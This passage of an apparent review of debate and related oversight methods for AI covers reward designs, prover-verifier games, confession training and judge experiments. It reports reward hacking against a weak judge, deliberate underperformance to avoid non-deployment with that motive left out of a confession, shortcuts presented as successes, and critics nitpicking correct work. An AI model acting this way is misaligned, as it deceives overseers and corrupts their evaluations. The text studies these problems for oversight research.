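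A designer could let the debater abandon its side. With equal weights and the earlier win rates, conceding that the answer is 704 would earn 0.5 for correctness, while arguing for 128 would earn 0.45 on average. The debater would concede, in effect choosing its own side, and the judge would then see two debaters arguing for the same answer.

Training can still reward a debater assigned to one side for the truth of individual statements. For example, a program can check whether a quotation appears in the source text, whichever side uses it. Rewarding accurate quotations would discourage made-up ones, but a debater could still mislead the judge with accurate quotations that leave out the important part.

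When debaters choose their own side, a truth reward for the final answer makes sense again, because a debater earns more by choosing a better answer. Irving and colleagues' original game allows this choice, and later researchers have called a version of the game *open debate*. Letting debaters choose may also make the contest fairer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they already held. A debater rewarded for winning would therefore have some reason to pick the answer it believes, although that answer may be wrong.

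Letting debaters choose their own answers also creates a problem when both are copies of the same model. They will often choose the same answer, and if it is wrong, neither has an incentive to attack it. A strong truth reward makes agreement even more likely, because both debaters will choose whichever answer seems most likely to be right.

The DeepMind design avoids this because only the proposer chooses an answer. But when the solution is correct, the critic is in much the same position as a debater assigned to the false side. It can concede, and early in training it often did, but conceding brought very little reward, and by the end it rarely conceded. One version of the instructions told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions and criticises only real flaws. Kenton and colleagues found that the reward overrode this instruction, and the critic learned the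 same nitpicking as one told to make the strongest case against the solution. Making such a critic honest about correct solutions probably requires changing its reward.

### Winning counts only if the answer is right

A designer can reward the judge's approval only when the answer is correct, instead of adding the two rewards. If every answer is labeled for correctness and the earlier win rates hold, a proposer gets 0.6 on average for a truthful argument and nothing for a misleading one. The designer doesn't have to choose a weight, and a proposer who becomes better at misleading the judge still gains nothing by doing so.

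Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used this idea at OpenAI to make solutions to school maths problems easier to check. A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the *verifier*, scores how likely each is to be correct. The prover plays one of two roles. In the helpful role it should be right and convincing, and in the sneaky role it should be wrong and convincing. The strictest version of the reward is:

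| Prover's role | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | The verifier's score |
| Helpful | Wrong | A fixed penalty |
| Sneaky | Right | A fixed penalty |
| Sneaky | Wrong | The verifier's score |

The sneaky prover is a debater assigned to the false side. Kirchner and colleagues gave it a usable reward by reversing the truth condition, so it can earn a reward only for a wrong answer. It supplies difficult examples for the verifier, which learns from the known answers to tell the two provers' solutions apart. The developers then retrain the provers against the improved verifier and repeat the cycle for several rounds.

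The strict condition worked badly in training. The sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but was slower to become convincing. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles settled into different styles, which the verifier could recognise without learning to find mistakes. A softer rule, which worked better, gives −1 to any solution that scores below its group's average. A solution that scores above average by 0.4, for example, earns +0.4 if its answer suits the role and −0.4 if it doesn't. The helpful prover therefore earns less for a right but unconvincing solution (−1) than for a wrong but convincing one (−0.4). Being right is no longer a strict condition, but solutions that are both right and convincing still earn the most.

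Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people benefited by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only to be correct made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors judged them less accurately. After training with the softer rule, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as before training, and more of them were correct. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

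The main drawback was lower accuracy. The prover trained for correctness alone solved about 80% of the problems and the helpful prover about 60%, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. The results also depended on the verifier's size. The method worked with a verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training computation. It became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that, and a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

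They also tried the game without the truth condition, rewarding the prover only with the verifier's score. In each round they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then trained the verifier on the results. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but another flawed pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions. This is weak evidence that the truth condition was needed to make solutions clearer to people.

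Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, removed most of the loss in accuracy by splitting the prover's work between two models. They first trained a *solver* only to be correct. A second model, the *translator*, then rewrote its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator, which had access to the right answer, wrote convincing arguments for wrong ones. On school maths problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right and the solver with the translator got 56.9%. A single prover trained similarly to Kirchner and colleagues' got 22.3%.

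That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee used small models and note that their single prover could not reason privately before writing its solution, which may have lowered its score. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Another problem is that a faithful translator has to present the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator still earns more for making that wrong answer convincing, but the reward Kim and Lee used in training penalizes an unusually convincing translation of a wrong answer.

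All of these games need a known answer for every training question. Suppose a designer has labels for only 10% of the questions and rewards winning on the rest, and the model can't tell which questions are labelled. A truthful argument earns 0.6 on average, as before. A misleading one earns nothing on the labelled questions but averages 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 overall. Honesty would earn more only if more than a third of the questions had labels, or if the designer deducted more than 2.1 points from the proposer for each wrong answer caught. If the model can recognise the unlabelled questions, the condition gives no protection there. Kirchner and colleagues hope that clear and correct writing will carry over to such questions, but did not test this.

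### Different rewards for different roles

A designer can remove the critic's reason to attack correct work by rewarding the critic for accuracy and letting only the proposer seek approval. Pulici and colleagues' critics, for example, get the highest reward for being right when the first answers were wrong. Kenton and colleagues briefly tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, but the critic learned to do this only slowly. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's reward is close to a calibration reward.

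*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used separate rewards to train a model to write mathematical proofs. Because a proof has no final number for a program to compare with an answer key, DeepSeek had mathematicians grade a sample of AI-written proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

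A *verifier* model then learned to list each proof's problems and predict the expert's grade. Its basic reward was 1 minus the difference between the two grades. For a proof the expert graded 1, the verifier earned 1 for a grade of 1, 0.5 for a grade of 0.5 and nothing for a grade of 0.

However, this reward depends only on the grade. If a proof deserves 0 because its third step is false, the verifier can invent a mistake in the fifth step, give a grade of 0 and still receive the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's criticisms as well, and trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the reported problems were real and justified the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so inventing a problem could reduce the reward to zero. On proofs set aside for testing, the average quality of the criticisms, as scored by the meta-verifier,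 rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. Because the verifier was trained to raise this same score, part of the increase may reflect what the meta-verifier scores highly rather than better criticism.

The model that writes the proofs has to convince the verifier, so most of its reward is still a persuasion reward, though from a judge trained on expert grades. Shao and colleagues noticed that this model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore required it to grade its own work as well. The proof's grade counts for 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment for the other 24%. If the assessment is otherwise good, the rewards are:

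| Verifier's grade for the proof | Model's own grade | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that can't solve the problem still earns 0.24 by admitting it. Deliberately writing a bad proof and admitting that it's bad doesn't earn more, since even a partly correct proof with an honest grade earns 0.62. A model earns the most by finding and fixing flaws before submitting. Damani and colleagues' combined reward for correctness and calibration has the same advantage.

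The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the scores don't just reflect the verifier's approval. The model used a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs for each problem, using 64 analyses of each proof, and improving the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The results show that training with separate rewards can produce a very capable system, but they don't show how much these rewards contributed, because Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparable model in a contest.

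The supply of expert grades also limits the method. As the proofs became harder to mark, Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each one many times and the meta-verifier check the criticisms. They labelled a proof correct if none of the criticisms held up. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human grading entirely. They report that the automatic grades agreed well with expert judgement. But if the verifier fails to detect a mistake in every analysis, the flawed proof is labelled correct and used in the verifier's next round of training. A proof-writing model can then learn to make that mistake more often.

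### Ground truth for the judge

Developers can also use ground truth to train the judge, while the debaters continue to compete for its approval. In the weighted-sum calculation, this reduces the win-rate gap without changing the weight on winning. If the judge becomes good enough that truthful arguments win more often than false ones even on unlabelled questions, the persuasion reward will favour honesty on those questions too. Other designs can't provide this incentive on questions that the model recognises as unlabelled.

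*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) tested part of this idea. *Weak-to-strong generalization* means training a strong model on a weaker model's answers and hoping that the strong model will do better than the weaker one. The weak model stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are.

Lang and colleagues turned four collections of questions into right-or-wrong judgements. Two copies of a model with 14 billion parameters argued for opposite verdicts, which the researchers assigned at random, over three turns. A weaker model with 7 billion parameters read the question and the debate, and trained on the correct verdict. Lang and colleagues trained four such judges per question set, each with different debates, and used their average opinion to label new questions. The strong model then trained on those labels. The table gives the accuracy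 of each model on test questions:

| Question set | Weak model alone | Strong model, ordinary weak labels | Strong model, debate-assisted labels | Strong model, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Reading (BoolQ) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| Everyday situations (CosmosQA) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Human preferences (AnthropicHH) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

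Lang and colleagues report how much of the gap between the first and last columns each method closed. On the science questions, debate raised this share from 44% to 76%, a gain of only 1.1 points, because the whole gap was 3.4 points. On the preference questions, the share doubled from 35% to 70%, but every model scored close to 50%, which is what guessing would give on a balanced set of right-or-wrong questions.

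Much of the benefit came from having several debates. With one judge and one debate per question, the strong model's accuracy improved by at most 0.2 points on any of the four sets. Four judges that all read the same debate were hardly better. Lang and colleagues didn't include four judges without debates in the comparison, so it's uncertain how much debating and averaging each contributed. Longer debates didn't help, because the debaters lost track of the arguments after about three turns.

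These debaters also were not trained to win and only followed instructions, so the experiment shows how a judge can learn from debates but not whether it can withstand debaters who are learning to fool it. For example, a judge may learn that confident, detailed arguments are usually right. Debaters rewarded for persuasion would soon add confidence and detail to wrong answers, and the judge's earlier training would then make it more likely to accept them.

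One remedy for a judge that can be fooled is to keep training it on the debaters' latest arguments. Kirchner and colleagues did this with their verifier, and it became harder to fool over successive rounds. But each round requires new labels, which can come only from questions whose answers somebody can check. The judge might therefore learn to recognise bad arguments about algebra but still be fooled by bad arguments about research plans.

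### A separate reward for an honest report

A model can also earn its usual reward for an answer and a separate reward for describing that answer honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tested this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a request, it is told to write a *confession* that lists what the answer should have done, says whether the answer did it, and mentions any doubts or difficult decisions. A second AI judge scores the confession only on honesty and completeness.

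The confession's score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a programming test and passed keeps its reward for passing, and earns more by admitting that it cheated. If confessing could reduce the reward for passing, the model would have a reason to hide the cheating in its confession as well as in its answer.

Models often identify the shortcuts they take. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examined 681 attempts at machine-learning tasks in which AI agents exploited a flaw in the task to get a good score. In 291 (43%), the agent identified the shortcut in its own account of the work but presented it as a success. If asked for a separate report, such a model might describe the shortcut as a breach of the task.

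Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the second judge is harder to exploit. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a cheat, so it earns more by cheating. It might then have a 50% chance of fooling the second judge with a false confession. But it knows how it cheated and can point to the exact lines of code. If the second judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, the model earns more by telling the truth.

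OpenAI tried this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with specific numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", whether or not the sentence had that many words. The judge became worse at detecting failures. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly all of its failures.

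Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure depends partly on how often it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, it failed to confess in about a fifth of those. OpenAI says that most of these failures came from confusion, where the model hadn't noticed its mistake or the instructions were unclear.

Barak and colleagues later compared a newer version of the model before and after confession training. The training made the model much more likely to say that it had broken a specific requirement when it had misbehaved, and changed little when it had behaved well. In one test, however, the confessions seemed to get worse. The model was given a note saying that the developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, so it had a reason to answer badly on purpose. It often admitted to giving wrong answers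 but left out the more worrying fact that it had been trying to stay below the limit.

In a debate, each debater could write a private report after the judge's decision, saying which answer it considered correct and which of its claims it had made up. This would work even for a debater assigned to the false side, since the truth reward would apply to the report and not to the conclusion it had to defend. The debater could argue for 128 as well as possible and then report that the answer was 704. The judge must not see the report before deciding, or a debater would lose by reporting honestly. OpenAI did not test the method on debaters, so this possible design has no results.

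OpenAI's second judge had no correct answers to compare the confessions with, so its score is still a persuasion reward, although the claims it judges are usually easier to check. The argument for expecting honest confessions is weaker when the cheating is too subtle for the judge to find or understand. Suppose the judge notices an omitted trick only 1% of the time, but misunderstands an honest explanation of it 5% of the time and marks the report down. The model then gets more reward by confessing to something small and leaving out the trick. A developer could set up some tasks with known tricks and check those reports against them, but would then have to hope that the model is equally honest about tricks that nobody planted.

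## Whether the true side wins before the judge

A persuasion reward favours honesty only if truthful arguments win more often than misleading ones, so the win-rate gap must be negative. Most experiments instead report the judge's accuracy. When the judge chooses between a right and a wrong answer, the gap is 1 minus twice the accuracy. For example, if the judge is correct 84% of the time, the truthful side wins 84% of debates and the misleading side wins 16%, so the gap is −0.68. The same formula works for consultancy, provided the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

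A judge who already knows most of the answers will usually side with the truth whatever the debaters say, so a negative gap doesn't prove that debating helped. Researchers therefore compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with accuracy under some other arrangement, and their results depend heavily on which one they choose. The simplest experiments use people or existing AI models as debaters, without training them to win.

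### Stories the judge has not read

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, with the whole story in front of them. They did better when they also saw short extracts the writers had picked, but adding the writers' arguments did not help further.

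The writers in that experiment had not replied to each other, which might have explained the result. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave the judges up to five minutes. The judges could also decline to answer. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time with only the story and extracts, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

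In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team. The judge could not read the story being debated and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In 91% of debates, the judge began with close to even odds on the two answers. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

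AI debaters soon did better on the same kind of task. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one rated most persuasive by a model that had not seen the story.

| What the judge had | Accuracy, AI judge | Accuracy, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
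| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

For the AI judge, the win-rate gap was −0.08 in consultancy and −0.52 in debate. The truthful side's advantage also grew as the debaters became more persuasive, whereas more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The judges' mistakes help to explain the difference. In 74% of the consultancies that people judged wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the truthful debater can quote that evidence. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the mistake was due to the truthful debater's poor choice of quotations, which a more skilful debater might avoid.

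Hiding the story helped debate in these experiments because the judge had to rely on the debaters for information. The judge could trust that information because software checked each quotation against the text. Accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, because a debater with the wrong answer could then make up a version of the story. When they kept the quotations and removed the arguments, accuracy was higher than in the normal debates. Much of the benefit apparently came from finding and verifying evidence, which fits the economic results on facts that people can withhold but can't fake.

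### Questions the judge can see in full

A person supervising a very capable AI system may have all the relevant information and still be unable to work out what follows from it. Khan and colleagues tested a case closer to this by having GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions, with nothing hidden from the judge. On nine of the ten sets, debate was less accurate than the best of several methods in which GPT-4 answered alone. Debates between GPT-4 copies did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either.

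Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), from the DeepMind group that later studied debate training, ran a larger test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated nine sets of questions, including maths, logic, science and image questions. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy across all nine. It was clearly better than asking the judge the question directly only where the judge could not see the source text, and even there, judges were most accurate when allowed to read the text.

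On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped one weak judge, GPT-3.5, and made no significant difference to another, Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without the debate, perhaps because it could not use the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did better without it, as it was as capable as the debaters and had little to learn from them.

These results make debate's advantage over consultancy look less impressive. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time alone, 65% after hearing a consultant and 78% after a debate. Debate beats consultancy by 13 points, but the judge would have done better without either. Comparing debate with an assigned consultant fairly tests whether an opponent limits the damage a misleading adviser can do. To show that debate helps the judge at all, researchers have to compare it with the judge working alone. Stronger forms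 of consultancy can also narrow the gap, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found with two separate consultants.

### Letting the debaters choose

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who would argue for the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the AI chose which answer to defend, by selecting the debates and consultancies they had already run in which the model's assigned answer matched the one it would have given on its own. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the model's own answer was right 84% of the time.

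Accuracy can be misleading here. A judge who agreed with every consultant would be right 84% of the time, but wrong answers would win as often as right ones, so the win-rate gap would be zero and the consultant would gain nothing by being right. The judges in the 2024 experiments came close to this, finding consultants about equally convincing whether right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers, and slightly worse at accepting right ones, when an opponent was present. On the questions with nothing hidden, debate left the strongest judge's overall accuracy roughly the same and lowered that of the weaker ones, but it gave the model more reason to be right.

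Letting debaters choose a side might also help the true side win, because models argue more persuasively for what they already believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found this difference in persuasiveness using 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models for their opinions several times, in different words, and kept only the questions on which every model's opinion was stable. The models then debated with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

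Their result seems to support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own opinions could plausibly explain it too. On a typical question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. If the judge shared the debaters' opinions, a model defending its own view was also defending the judge's. Another model, GPT-5, rated the arguments *against* the debaters' own opinions as clearer and more relevant, which also supports this explanation. The models also often switched sides when told that the judge held the opposite opinion. When a model can choose its side, it may therefore pick the one it expects the judge to like rather than the one it believes.

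### When the critic knows more than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), one model writes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees. Neither is assigned a side, and both can then defend their positions. A weaker model from the same family decides whether the solution is right. In the comparison condition, the first model defends its own solution without a critic, which is a harder baseline to beat than consultancy with an assigned side.

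In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added maths problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. The table shows the judge's *macro-F1*, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to its verdicts on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting every solution.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Solution and the proposer's defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
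| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

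Debate clearly beat the proposer's defence for three of the five pairs on code and logic. With Gemini, the average of the judge's accuracy on right and on wrong solutions rose by 14.0 percentage points, which moves the win-rate gap 28 points in favour of the true side. But the gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt cut the larger Qwen pair's improvement on code from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge did better with it when there was no critic.

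The maths results are weaker than Elasky and colleagues' count of two successes in three pairs implies. In maths, the proposer's defence made every judge worse. Debate did better than a judge who read only the solution with the larger Qwen pair, about the same with gpt-oss, and worse with the smaller Qwen pair.

Most of the improvement on code and logic came from rejecting wrong solutions. A critic could give the judge an input that made a program fail, or an example that did not fit the proposed rule. Even a fairly weak judge can check such specific claims. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. Without a critic, it had rejected too many correct solutions, so the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them.

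*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* traces success to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the two pairs that failed on code, the critic was hardly any better at telling them apart than the judge was without the critique, so the judge had little to gain by listening. All five debater models were better at checking solutions than at writing them, including the two whose debates failed, so that advantage isn't enough by itself.

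The failing judges also checked less once a critic had spoken. When the smaller gpt-oss model reached the right verdict, it had done its own checking 82% of the time after the proposer's defence but only 31% of the time after a debate. In the other cases it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. The successful judges almost always checked. But both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so we can't tell from five pairs which condition matters more or whether less capable models fail at both.

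Even the successful judges may rely heavily on the critic. On the code problems, the judge in the larger Qwen pair classified 87.5% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Some of this drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is often just "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. That works well as long as the critic is trying to give the right answer and usually does.

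The critic in these experiments had no reason to mislead anyone. One commenter on the June results objected that the method was a "scaffolded grader", a judge with an assistant, rather than adversarial debate. The objection seems right, since Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first message was enough and the later speeches made no measurable difference. The results are good evidence that a knowledgeable critic can help a weaker judge, but they are much less informative about a critic rewarded for winning, like the one in the DeepMind experiments.

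### Human judges and AI judges

Some human judges start a debate with false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Both groups judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, and the mainstream group benefited more. Among mainstream judges who started wrong and stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence more than debate did.

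Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people with AI judges on 100 questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thought supersonic passenger aircraft never existed might have to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only funded research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two answers, with no source text hidden from the judge.

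People who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single consultant fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The groups started at different levels, so comparing their changes probably overstates debate's advantage. In final scores, the debate group was about nine points ahead. Its 57.6% corresponds to a win-rate gap of −0.15, so the true side had an advantage, but a much smaller one than in the hidden-story experiments.

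Other participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate. This might mean they had corrected their general belief, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Most of the AI judges improved little or not at all:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
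| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The results are not fully comparable, because the larger models, though generally weaker than the debaters, already answered most of these questions correctly and had less room to improve. Gemma's result is more worrying, because this small model was reasonably accurate before the debates and they reduced its accuracy to the level of chance.

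To make the models' position more like that of the human participants, Carro and colleagues instructed each one to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic. Averaged over both beliefs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.8% before the debate to 60.9% after it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. When given a false belief, it chose the right answer 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. It may have kept the false belief only because it was instructed to hold it, whereas a person with a mistaken belief has no such instruction.

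Khan and colleagues had also found that people judged debates better than models did. Their AI judges were overconfident, favoured longer arguments and sometimes trusted quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. Human judges tended to be underconfident. But AI judges have improved greatly since then, and training a model on large numbers of human verdicts would be expensive, so the practical question is often whether a particular AI judge is good enough.

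### Tricks of presentation

People have exploitable weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote 68 AI debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom readers often blamed. In 64 of the debates, one side used a persuasive trick: putting a favourable interpretation first to anchor the judge, using faulty logic, adding technical jargon or making its argument longer. The true and false sides used these tricks equally often. Each of 369 people who hadn't read the story read one debate and said who they thought was the culprit.

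On average, a trick moved people 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. An effect of 8.6 points would cancel truth's advantage among Carro and colleagues' human judges, reducing their accuracy from 57.6% to 49%. It would leave most of that advantage in the hidden-story debates, where accuracy was 88%.

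The tricks in this experiment were probably more effective than average, because Liu and colleagues first tested each debate on six AI models and kept it only if the trick persuaded at least one model and turned none against the side using it. Only one side used a trick in each debate, whereas two trained debaters might both learn it and partly cancel each other out. The study shows that style can sway a verdict, but it had no one judge the cases without a debate, so it doesn't show that debate is worse than the alternatives.

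People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the true side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier. Across all four stories, accuracy was only a little above chance.

Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. Judges who correctly identified which side had used a trick were also less likely to choose that side. Both results make it worth testing whether telling judges what to look for would help, though neither proves that it would.

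### Several judges instead of one

Khan and colleagues combined up to six people's verdicts on the same question in a vote that gave more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Combining three verdicts from an AI judge raised its accuracy by about 4 percentage points in debates but slightly lowered it in consultancy.

Carro and colleagues found a smaller benefit among people. After a debate, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3%. These are the best results in their study, nearly 20 points above the same groups' votes before the debate. But individual judges in the same experiments were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so voting added only 1 to 4 points.

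The benefits differ roughly as we would expect from probability. If three independent judges are each right 88% of the time, their majority is right 96% of the time. If each is right 61% of the time, the majority is right only 66% of the time. Voting improves accuracy a lot when the judges are good but only a little when they are close to guessing, and it reduces accuracy when most of them share a false belief.

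Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy. After a debate, groups of people were right 63.0% of the time before talking to each other and 62.2% afterwards. When the judges were three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 told to hold differing beliefs, requiring them to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and those with the right answer gave in more often than those with a wrong one.

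Panels of different models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven mixed judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of Claude fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the right one than the reverse. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference, so variety seems to matter more than size, which is consistent with the theoretical case for diverse juries.

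### What gives truth the advantage

The honest debater had the largest advantage when it could show the judge decisive evidence that the judge could verify, such as a genuine quotation from a story or an input that makes a program fail. Debate helped less when the judge already knew as much as the debaters or could not follow their arguments. The honest debater also has to find this evidence and present it well, which many debaters in these experiments failed to do.

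The win-rate gap can differ greatly between questions, so a good average can hide questions where the false side usually wins. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions, but only 30% of the time on the fifth of questions where it holds a false belief. Its overall accuracy is 78%, which gives a gap of −0.56, but the gap on the questions where it holds a false belief is +0.40. A proposer that learns to recognise those questions will get more reward by telling the judge what it already believes. Debate rewards truth on those questions only if it changes the judge's mind more than half the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debates corrected some false beliefs, but AI judges given a false belief usually kept it.

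Truth's advantage also means little unless the dishonest side is trying to win. The models in these experiments had been trained to be helpful and honest, and Khan and colleagues found that a model assigned a wrong answer would often concede or point out its own mistakes, especially in subjects like maths. Judges would then choose the right answer without learning to resist a determined liar. The measured advantage may therefore be larger than it would be against debaters that had practised misleading the same judge thousands of times.

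## What happens when models are trained to win

A debater in training tries thousands of arguments on the same judge, and the ones that win become more common. Truthful arguments may or may not keep their advantage under this pressure. Only a few teams have trained language models this way, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things.

### Better debates about hidden stories

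Researchers at Anthropic tried training debaters in 2023, but this did not make the judge significantly more accurate. The first success came a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Arnesen, Rein and Michael used questions about stories that the judge could not read. Two copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, each argued for an assigned answer and quoted the story in support. The team trained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on people's verdicts from earlier experiments, which made its stated confidence more reliable.

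At each turn, the debater in training wrote two versions of its speech. The team continued the debate from both, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in that debater's side. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct. The model's win rate against an average version of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training consultants in a similar way also made them more convincing, but did not make the judge more accurate.

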